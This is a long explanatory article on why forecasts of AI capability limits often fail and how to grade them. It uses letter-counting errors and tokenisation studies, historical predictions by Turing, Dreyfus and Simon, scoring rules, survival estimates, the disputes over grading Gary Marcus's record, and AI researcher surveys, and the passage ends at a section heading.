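# Why forecasts of AI capability limits often fail, and how to grade them

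## What it means to say that AI cannot do something

People have predicted what AI will not do since the field began in the 1950s. A limit forecast is a prediction that AI, or one kind of AI, will never gain a stated ability, or will not gain it by a given date. Forecasters often also name a bottleneck, which is the missing ability or scarce input, such as data or electricity, that they think holds progress back. Many limit forecasts have failed, some have held up, and many others were worded too vaguely to judge.

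Most of today's forecasts concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set them by running the function over enormous amounts of writing and adjusting the numbers slightly whenever the prediction is off. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. Researchers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. In tool use, a model writes a request, such as a few lines of computer code, another program carries it out, and the result is added to the text that the model continues.

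### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "AI cannot count the letters in a word" has at least four readings, and people slide between them without noticing.

| What the claim is about | Letter-counting version | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's system | This chatbot miscounts the r's in "strawberry" | A fair repeat of the test on the same chatbot |
| A method | No model that takes in text as multi-letter chunks can count letters reliably | One such model that can |
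| All machines | No machine can count letters | Any machine that can (a one-line program does) |
| A date | No chatbot will count letters reliably before 2028 | One that does so before 2028 |

If no machine can do a task, then no method will achieve it by any date. But the failure of one method, or failure by a given date, doesn't show that no machine can do the task. Similarly, a failed test shows only that one system failed that test. Drawing a conclusion about the system's method requires a bridging premise, an unproved step from the test result to a claim about future systems. If a chatbot miscounts, for example, the premise would be that every model of its type shares whatever caused the error. That may be true, but the test doesn't establish it.

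A claim that AI will not do something by a certain date can come true for reasons unrelated to ability, such as funding running out or nobody caring to build the system. It can also prove false even though the forecaster was right about the limits of one method, if someone else succeeds with a different one.

### How many r's in "strawberry"?

In late August 2024 people were passing round examples of chatbots that miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected some of them, including a complaint from the author John Scalzi that a chatbot which had conceded the right number went back to a wrong one when asked again. The usual explanation is tokenisation, which works like this:

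1. Before training, the developers run a separate program, the tokeniser, over a large sample of text. In the commonest method, byte-pair encoding, it starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, joins them into one unit, and repeats until it has a vocabulary of the size the developers want. The units are called tokens.
2. When a user types "strawberry", the tokeniser cuts it up. One widely used tokeniser makes three tokens: "str", "aw" and "berry".
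3. It swaps each token for that token's number in the vocabulary.
4. For each number the model looks up a long list of values, the embedding, which training has adjusted. All later arithmetic works on these lists.

The number a model receives for "berry" doesn't indicate that the word has two r's. The model can only learn that from its training text, and Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Strawberry Problem* that people hardly ever write down which letters a word contains, since any reader can see them. They trained small models on 19 artificial text-editing tasks. The models learned to work with letters late in training and rather suddenly, and even later when the vocabulary was larger.

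Counting is also difficult because a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits the steps it has for keeping a running total unless it writes the total out as it goes. This written intermediate reasoning is called a chain of thought. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) varied both the use of chain of thought and the tokenisation. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, random strings of a's and b's and asked for the number of a's, using 1,000 strings per condition. In some runs the letters were written together and the tokeniser merged them, while in others quotation marks and commas kept each letter in its own token.

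| Share of correct counts | Merged tokens | One letter per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| 10–20 letters, written steps | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 30–40 letters, written steps | 2.0% | 56.1% |

On the short strings, the model was still wrong about half the time with either change alone, but making both changes eliminated nearly all the errors. On the long strings, both changes together raised accuracy to only 56.1%, so the model still had some trouble with long counts even when the tokens were no longer an obstacle.

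Researchers still disagree about how much tokenisation contributes to letter-counting errors. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested seven models on words from a pool of 175,000 strings. When the models had to count a named letter, their accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average). It correlated more strongly with the true count (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21). *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) likewise traces most errors to words in which letters repeat.

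The conflict is smaller than it looks. Uzan and Pinter compared words using existing tokenisers, which split hardly any ordinary words into single letters, so their correlations are little evidence of what happens when every letter gets its own token. They reasonably object that inserting extra characters makes the input unlike the model's training text, but it is hard to see why that would have raised accuracy.

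Language models hold a good deal of information about how words are spelled, so one popular version of the explanation goes too far. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), models "cannot reason over the word because they only receive a number". In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read letter properties off the internal values of 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). In all 16, the values at a word's own tokens predicted its first, last and most frequent letter better than cruder clues such as word length. About 70% of that information was already in the embedding. When the prompt asked about the letters, a further signal appeared in the later layers, and it was stronger in larger models. At least for these properties, the main difficulty seems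 to be using the spelling information.

Several different changes removed the "strawberry" error. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* reports that GPT-4 counted correctly when a user asked it to list the letters first. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, succeeded without that prompt but took around 22 seconds. A model with a code tool can run a program to count the letters. Cosma and colleagues added a small module that feeds each token's letters to the model, and Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, vary how words split into tokens during training. Extra reasoning does not always help. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), accuracy on tasks of this kind rose and then fell as models reasoned for longer.

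### Flaws, shortfalls and durable bottlenecks

An implementation artefact is a failure caused by one feature of a particular system or test, and it disappears when that feature changes. Miscounting letters in short words is close to a pure example. A durable bottleneck is a limit that persists across changes of prompt, tools, test format and scale, and that only a new method can remove, if anything can. A large class of shortfalls falls between the two and shrinks as models grow, with no change of design.

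*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the middle class, a test of whether models can count the characters in a string. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. Tokenization affected accuracy here too. Among models answering without a chain of thought, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so length may account for part of that drop.

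Models' failure on another task in the same benchmark looks more durable. The model gets a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and must return exactly the text between them. The best score was 6.75%, and Qwen3.5 stayed at 0.5% when its size increased from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters. Larni and colleagues present the task as a probe of "what current architectures cannot do", but their largest model has 32 billion parameters, they tested none of the leading commercial systems, and they recommend using an ordinary library function for such jobs. Their results support a solid claim about some mid-sized systems working unaided. Extending that claim to architectures requires a further assumption, and nobody has yet tried most of the changes that could prove the broader claim wrong.

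The same failure can therefore persist under some conditions and be easy to overcome under others. Anyone who calls something a bottleneck has to specify the conditions.

### What a gradeable forecast has to state

A gradable forecast of an AI limit specifies a task, a class of systems, the conditions allowed, a threshold and a date. "AI can't count letters" specifies only a rough task. A gradable version might be: "No language model on public sale by 31 December 2027, answering in text at the first attempt and without running code, will give the right count for at least 99% of 1,000 word-and-letter pairs drawn at random from an English dictionary." The rule for deciding whether a forecast was right is called the resolution criterion, and ideally the forecaster sets it in advance. Scoring rules, which turn forecasts and outcomes into scores, can't be applied without one.

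Changing any of these elements can change whether the claim is true. On Uzan and Pinter's benchmark, GPT-4o counted a named letter correctly 89.5% of the time but found the position of a letter's last occurrence only 63.1% of the time. Whether GPT-4o "can handle letters" depends on which task the forecaster had in mind and whether about 90% accuracy is good enough. The conditions matter at least as much, as the jump in GPT-4o mini's counting accuracy from 45.7% to 96.8% shows. They should also cover how much effort testers must put into getting a model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation.

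A single example does not represent a whole task well. In April 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could count the r's in "strawberry" "at long last". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three. TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) reports that the reporter's ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, answered correctly for "strawberry" but found only two r's in "cranberry". TechRadar guessed that particular cases had been patched. Even if that guess is wrong, a forecast that named only "strawberry" would have failed that day, although the weakness remained.

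People who say that AI cannot do something most often leave out which class of systems they mean. In September 2026 a video spread in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, after describing its underlying model as GPT-6. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's correction that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. The clip is good evidence about a product that people use, but it is no evidence about GPT-6. Known remedies also do not reach every product at once. In May of that year, Google's search summaries found two p's in "Google", and the company called counting within words a known challenge for language models, according to Shrivastava in *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing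 to spell basic words*.

### Early errors in both directions

Arguments of this kind predate the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed judging a machine by its conversation, discussed a family of objections he called "arguments from various disabilities". They grant that machines can do many things but claim that nobody will ever make one do X, where X might be telling right from wrong, learning from experience or enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing wrote that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he thought most of them rested on unconscious induction. People had seen thousands of machines, each useful for only one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be like that. He attributed many of the limits to small storage, at a time when a capacity of even a thousand digits had until recently been very rare. In the terms used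 above, he considered them shortfalls that would shrink as storage grew.

His reply undermines the reasons for the objections without proving any of them false. The limits of existing machines are weak evidence of what future machines will be unable to do, but a limit found in machines of very different designs would be stronger evidence than one that existing machines share because they are all small.

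The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of AI research. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he remarked that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his critics said the loss had proved his prediction wrong. Dreyfus answered that he had been describing the programs of the day. His wording supports that answer, but he also argued in the paper that the field's methods lacked something human players have, so readers could reasonably take the remark as a forecast. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, an approach whose prospects Dreyfus had doubted.

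In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke attributed such mistakes to failures of nerve and failures of imagination. A failure of nerve happens when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. Clarke's examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against practical flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew. A failure of imagination happens when the decisive fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't allow for that possibility. Auguste Comte, for example, declared that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, but spectroscopy later made it possible to find out. The distinction is useful, but Clarke was collecting sceptics who turned out to be wrong, so his examples cannot be used to estimate how often sceptics are wrong.

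Enthusiasts have also made forecasts that failed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be improving their own design and setting off an explosion in science. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives more recent examples, including Elon Musk's 2019 promise of more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year.

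Mitchell blames such forecasts on a few recurring fallacies. One, which Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, is to treat any success on a narrow task as progress toward general intelligence. Another is to assume that what people find easy, such as walking down a crowded pavement, must be easy for machines. This second fallacy can also make forecasts too pessimistic, because someone who judges difficulty by human effort will expect machines to take longer to master mathematics than they do. Mitchell described it as an open debate whether more data and larger networks would fix the brittleness of the systems of 2021 or whether something more fundamental was missing.

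Early optimism about AI was also milder and less widespread than later accounts suggest. Working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 but found that several famous forecasts were milder in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in an accompanying passage he expected people to keep their advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% put human-level machines more than fifty years away.

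The most extravagant forecast of the period may not be genuine. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and a colleague who had spent time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary. Minsky's denial is also hard to check. He later claimed to have held a far more cautious view at the time, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for that view dates from 1981.

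## How to grade an old prediction

Hardly any old prediction comes with a marking scheme. Anyone who grades one has to reconstruct the scheme, and a choice made along the way can flip the verdict. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Find the exact words and the date, in the original and not in a later quotation.
2. Write down the resolution criterion that a reader of that day would have accepted, before looking up what happened.
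3. Decide which systems count and what aids they may use.
4. Choose a score.
5. Work out how a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues", would have scored on the same question.
6. Have somebody other than the forecaster do the judging.

### From a sentence to a test

A grader has to wait for different things depending on the prediction. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) sorts predictions into four types.

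| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome: a milestone by a date | An AI will pass the Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) by 2000 |
| Scenario: if certain conditions hold, a result follows | Human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment |
| Plan: a given method would reach a goal | Scanning a human brain and simulating it would produce AI |
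| Issue or metastatement: a claim about obstacles or about the whole field | Nobody can build AI without a new understanding of epistemology |

A grader can score a timeline, such as "No chatbot will do X before 2028", once its date arrives. A grader can score a scenario only if its conditions come true, and a plan only if somebody carries it out. "Language models can never do X" is a metastatement.

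Armstrong and Sotala also recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction. Some used a causal model, which derives the outcome from known mechanisms, and others extended a trend without explaining it. Some took the outside view, grouping the case with similar ones and expecting the same pattern. The remaining methods were philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Recording the method matters because one person can have a good model and poor judgement.

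Metastatements need the most work, because many give a grader nothing to look up. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend extracting the most reasonable falsifiable version of such a claim. One of their examples is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. Lucas's conclusion puts no limit on how well a machine can perform, so the paper replaces it with a milder one, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. The paper also warns graders not to exaggerate a claim they dislike or weaken one they favour, but its own example comes close to the second mistake, because almost any outcome would fit "will be a problem" and Lucas was arguing for something much stronger. A grader who extracts a milder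 version should grade that version and leave the original unresolved.

The exact words matter because people revise their old claims, often without noticing. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge only what the forecaster wrote at the time. Dreyfus later said he had never called AI achievements impossible, but they give this no weight because he had written of computers' abilities in 1965 that "the boundary may be near". They also credit him with foreseeing, in the same 1965 text, that the optimism of the day would fade and that ambiguous language would give machines great trouble.

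Graders are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was bound to happen and that people should have seen it coming. Armstrong and colleagues try to correct for it with the example of the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave the field its name. The organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. The organisers included some of the most accomplished people in computing and had broken the problem down carefully, so a neutral reader had far better reasons to trust them than to trust Dreyfus, an outsider, ten years later. Yet the proposal was badly wrong, and much of what Dreyfus wrote was right. A grader should therefore mark a forecast's accuracy separately from whether it was reasonable.

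Predictions about benchmark scores can be hard to grade because benchmarks change. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence behind such forecasts up to 12 August 2026, using a sample of 62 systems. Some of that evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR has revised its test, and seven systems in the sample have results on both versions. Costa's fitted line implies that a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. With only seven systems, this estimate is rough, and the data are compatible with anything from 2.0 to 2.6. A prediction that no model will reach a ten-hour horizon by some date could be true on one version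 and false on the other. Costa wants forecasters to name the version, the exact model, the tools and software around it, its computing budget and the judge.

### The Brier score and the log score

If the forecaster gave the event a probability *p*, we can grade the forecast with a scoring rule. Let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

- Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²
- Log score = ln(*p*) if the event happened, and ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't

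A Brier score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. A log score is 0 at best and has no lower limit. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, two groups gave 2.3% and 8.6% to an AI achievement that then happened. Their scores, with a coin flip for comparison, are:

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | ln 0.023 = −3.77 |
| 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 | ln 0.086 = −2.45 |
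| 50% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.250 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |

Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*. Their expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², and lower is better. Its slope as *p* changes is 2(*p* − *q*), so the score is lowest only when *p* equals *q*. A similar calculation gives the same result for the log score.

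The Brier score makes it hard to tell a cautious sceptic from an absolute one. If one of fifty possible breakthroughs happens, a forecaster who gave each a 2% chance averages 0.0196, and a forecaster who gave each a 0% chance averages 0.0200. The log score clearly separates the two, giving the first an average of −0.098 and the second minus infinity.

This infinite penalty is also the log score's weakness. A single confident error can outweigh years of good forecasts, and no later forecast can make up for giving 0% to something that happened. A grader can avoid this by treating every 0% as, say, 1%, but then much of the result depends on the grader's choice of 1%.

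Neither score shows whether 2.3% was a foolish forecast. An event with a true chance of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries. We need many forecasts from the same forecaster to check whether events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. Even a large set of forecasts can mislead if they all concern one technology, since a single breakthrough may settle many of them at once.

Most forecasts of AI limits don't come with a probability, so it is better to grade them as a hit or a miss, even though this loses some detail. Reading "AI will not do this" as 0% seems harsh, and reading it as 5% means inventing a number the forecaster never gave.

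### Something to beat

A forecaster with a mean Brier score of 0.15 may be excellent or useless, depending on how easy the questions were. The usual remedy is to score a baseline forecast on the same questions and calculate

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean Brier score ÷ baseline's mean Brier score).

If the baseline scores 0.20, the forecaster's skill is 0.25. Zero means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse.

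The choice of baseline matters when grading AI forecasts. The "no change" rule predicts that AI still won't be able to do at the deadline what it can't do today. This rule is hard to beat over three months but often wrong over five years. Many people who forecast AI limits make the same prediction, so they can't score better than the rule. To earn credit, they have to identify abilities that other people wrongly expected AI to gain by the deadline.

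The baseline "the trend continues" is harder to beat. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) reviews the forecasting literature and reports that a simple exponential curve fits progress in many technologies surprisingly well. Short-range forecasts generally do better than long-range ones, and numerical forecasts do better than verbal ones. But this baseline needs a measurable trend, and the evidence for AI is thin. Only seven of Costa's 62 systems have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the parameters private, 19 have no public estimate of training compute. METR's programme also produced 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit (73%), so a bias in its tasks would affect most of the record.

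These figures describe a selected sample, but they mean that a smooth curve of ability against computing power may rest on a few data points. Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting AI is hopeless, and suggests a backtest as a safeguard. The forecaster first sets a rule and a scoring method, then applies the rule to past data and counts how often it would have been right.

### Claims with no end date

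Waiting can refute a claim that AI will never do something, but it can't confirm it. Statisticians would call a claim that hasn't been refuted yet right-censored, which means that its final lifetime is still unknown when the study ends, like that of a patient who is alive at the end of a medical trial. A prediction that AI won't do something before 2028 can be confirmed when 2028 begins, if AI still hasn't done it.

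A simple count of failed claims can mislead when some claims are right-censored, meaning they haven't failed yet but still could. For example, suppose that out of ten claims that "AI will never do X", six proved false after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 years, and the other four have held so far for 2, 3, 4 and 6 years. The simple count gives a failure rate of 60%, but it treats a claim that has held for two years the same as one that will always hold, and some of the newer claims will probably fail later.

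The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each claim for as long as it has been observed. For each age at which a claim was proved wrong, the grader calculates the share of claims still under observation that survived past that age. The grader then multiplies these shares together.

| Age in years | Claims under observation | Fell at this age | Survived this point | Survived so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
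| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 60% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 48% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 24% |

Only five claims remain at age 3 because two fell at age 2 and another, still standing, is only two years old, so it drops out after the second row. On this estimate, about 24% of claims survive five years.

The five-year estimate of 76% is fragile because only two claims were old enough to inform its last step. If the one that fell at five years had lasted slightly longer, the estimate would be 52%. The method also assumes that recent claims fall at the same rate as old ones, which is doubtful for AI because progress has sped up and some sceptics have learned to word their claims more carefully. The estimate also leaves open whether the surviving claims will ever fall.

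An optimistic prediction with no deadline, such as "Machines will one day do all human work," can come true at any time but can never be proven false. Marking it wrong because it hasn't happened yet is the same mistake as marking a "never" claim right because it hasn't been refuted yet.

### Letting someone else judge

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them in random order, which produced 531 verdicts. A prediction counted if it came true by 2011, two years after the target date. The volunteers judged predictions true or weakly true in 42% of verdicts and false or weakly false in 46%, and they couldn't classify the rest. In assessments that Kurzweil himself commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%).

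Some of that gap may come from how each assessor divided the book into statements. Independent judges also disagree with each other, but their scores are much closer to one another than to the commissioned scores. A second group of volunteers, working without randomisation or blinding, put 57% of the statements on the false side. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive, given how specific many of the predictions were, and concluded that Kurzweil's trend-based model deserved more trust than his self-assessment. They would also hide the forecaster's name from the judges where possible, or at least have the judges ask themselves whether they would give a different author the same verdict.

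Outsiders can also catch graders' errors if the graders publish their data. Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster had given a 50% chance. Their paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's.

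That finding came from a misread spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the public data has no column that records who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column that recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, in which one of the values was "expert authority". Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, though the 2014 paper repeats the original finding. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like ability), 54% of predictions put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Both groups are small, so the difference is only suggestive.

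### Marcus's predictions for 2024

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, made seven short predictions for 2024 and later gave himself seven out of seven. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, to grade them too, and Habryka gave him 3.25.

Habryka used an inversion test. He wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two looked more correct in retrospect.

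| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's mark | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | More than 20, judging by training compute |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models such as o3 were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | True enough, though vague |
| Very little "moat" (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Unclear, since the same companies stayed in front |
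| No robust solution to hallucinations (confident falsehoods) | 1 | Plainly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies everywhere were rushing to adopt AI |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Large profits across the industry, in few hands |

The test is good at exposing vague predictions, because a vague prediction and its opposite can both seem to describe the year quite well. But it works properly only when the two versions cover every possible outcome between them, as "seven to ten" and "fewer than seven or more than ten" do. Habryka's opposite of modest lasting adoption was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. That leaves a wide gap between the two extremes and drops the word "lasting". His opposite of the second prediction was that a massive advance took place, with no mention of GPT-5. Marcus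 got zero on both predictions.

Marcus replied that the grading was uncharitable. He wrote that only a couple of models matched GPT-4 when he made the prediction, and that his forecast of seven to ten such models had surprised people. He also said that practically everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, while he had named it as an explicit yardstick and been right. He added that companies trying AI is different from their adopting it, and that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits, which included those of chip makers such as Nvidia.

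Marcus has a good case on GPT-5. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear before January 2025. It didn't, so the market's Brier score was 0.578, and anyone who had flatly said "no GPT-5 in 2024" would have beaten that baseline easily. His case is weaker on the number of models, because he chose to give an upper limit and the true number exceeded it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about wording. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it only in 2025, and it was unclear whether an announcement counted. The prediction also depended on what OpenAI chose to call its products. One reader of the exchange proposed a better version, roughly that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, through more of the same kind of training. That version would have proved true with little argument, although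 the reader thought few people he knew would have bet against it. Habryka allowed that a fair grader might give a score as high as four out of seven, or at a stretch five.

### 2,218 claims and two chatbots

Seven predictions are too few to establish anyone's record. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* describes a much larger grading of Marcus's claims, which davegoldblatt published in the GitHub repository marcus-claims-dataset. Language models extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT then judged the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and a further step reconciled their verdicts.

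Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims the models could check. He did best on specific technical faults. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, which frontpage reproduces, davegoldblatt wrote that the models marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. Marcus's claims that deep learning is hitting a wall also did badly, and he made more of them as the contrary evidence grew.

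Readers in that discussion objected that many of the "supported" claims were trivial. One such claim, about a generated picture, was "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand". I think this is the most damaging objection, because a critic who makes a hundred safe remarks and one bold forecast that fails will score 99%.

 A fairer count would group the remarks by the conclusion that Marcus drew from them and mark the conclusion.

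The readers also complained that the grading was circular, because language models were judging claims about the failings of language models. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test in which ChatGPT judged whether research had upheld each of more than 700 scientific hypotheses. It was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025, and current models are stronger. If 70% of a critic's claims were true, a judge that was 80% accurate on both true and false claims would mark 62% of them true. Random errors like these pull the result towards 50%, so a finding that the critic was more right than wrong would still hold. Errors that mostly go in one direction are more dangerous, for instance if a model tends to agree with any confident statement.

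Nobody can check from the published files whether errors fall mostly in one direction, because Claude's verdicts come without reasons or sources. davegoldblatt conceded this and accepted that the dataset is closer to a structured first draft. ChatGPT's verdicts do cite documents, but these come from AI companies, which have little reason to publish confirmation of their critics' complaints. People could fix much of this with little effort by judging a random 200 of the claims without seeing the models' verdicts. This would give the share of true claims to within about seven percentage points.

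The bubble claims also show that predictions without dates are hard to grade. On 5 November 2026 Marcus wrote that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". Whether or not it had, an undated claim that the bubble would burst was still open in March, so "contradicted" was the wrong verdict.

### A forecaster that publishes its misses

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids several of these problems. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the following twelve months, and the next edition grades them without changing the wording. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial got the direction right but failed on a stated condition, such as the size of a deal or the company involved.

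| How partials count | All 69 predictions | The ten made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As misses | 48% | 20% |
| As half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| As hits | 67% | 70% |

Five of the ten predictions made in 2025 were graded as partials, so that year's result is poor or good depending on how partials are counted. The authors do the grading themselves and advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. They publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can regrade the list.

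The paper argues that its 48% success rate shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because many of its predictions concern unlikely events, and always predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but be useless. That is right, but the predictions have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or say how far they beat such a rule. A 48% success rate would be superb if a typical prediction on the list had a 20% chance of coming true, but poor if it had a 60% chance.

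Many of the State of AI Report's wrong predictions were too early. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The 2024 report marked this as a miss, but spending passed that level soon afterwards. The report has also been too pessimistic, as when it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

### One history, two stories

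Someone could quote accurately from this list and still select predictions to fit their view. They could quote the billion-dollar prediction and leave out the robots to portray AI as a field of hype, or do the opposite to show that people underestimate AI.

The verdict on early computer chess forecasts also depends on which examples are chosen. Simon's missed deadline makes the enthusiasts look bad, while Dreyfus's loss to Mac Hack does the same for the sceptics. Marcus's record is also mixed. His complaints about hallucinations have held up fairly well, but *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* points to his lists of questions that models failed, most of which later models answered.

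Selective quotation of the hypothetical "never" claims can also support either story. Sceptics seem always wrong if a report quotes only the six claims that were proved false, and never refuted if it quotes only the four that still stand.

A grader can reduce selection bias by choosing predictions with a rule that ignores outcomes, such as taking every prediction in a named series or a random draw from everything one person published. The grader then reports the whole sample, including claims that are too vague to grade or still unresolved. Some bias remains even after a systematic search of the literature, like the one behind Armstrong and Sotala's database, because predictions are published partly because they are striking, and a person who privately expected slow, uneven progress may never have written that down.

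## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys keep people from picking predictions after the fact, because everyone answers the same questions before the outcome is known. The largest long-running one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with almost identical wording. The December 2024 results did not come out until September 2026, after events had settled one of the most striking questions.

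### Who answered

For the first two rounds, the organisers invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 and 738 people responded. In 2023 they expanded to six venues and received 2,778 responses. For the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, which fell to 1,580 after they removed people invited by mistake. The response rate fell each round, from 21% to 17%, 15% and then 10%.

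Because so many people decline, those who answer may not be representative. To reduce this risk, the organisers pay respondents and mention only the future of AI progress in the invitation, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. As a group they expect human-level AI sooner, so their lower response rate makes the combined forecast slightly too late.

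*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, raises the opposite worry, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. But the leading AI companies now publish less at the six venues, so the sample probably has too few of their staff. Those staff probably expect faster progress than academics do, so having too few of them probably also makes the survey's dates later.

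### From three answers to a curve

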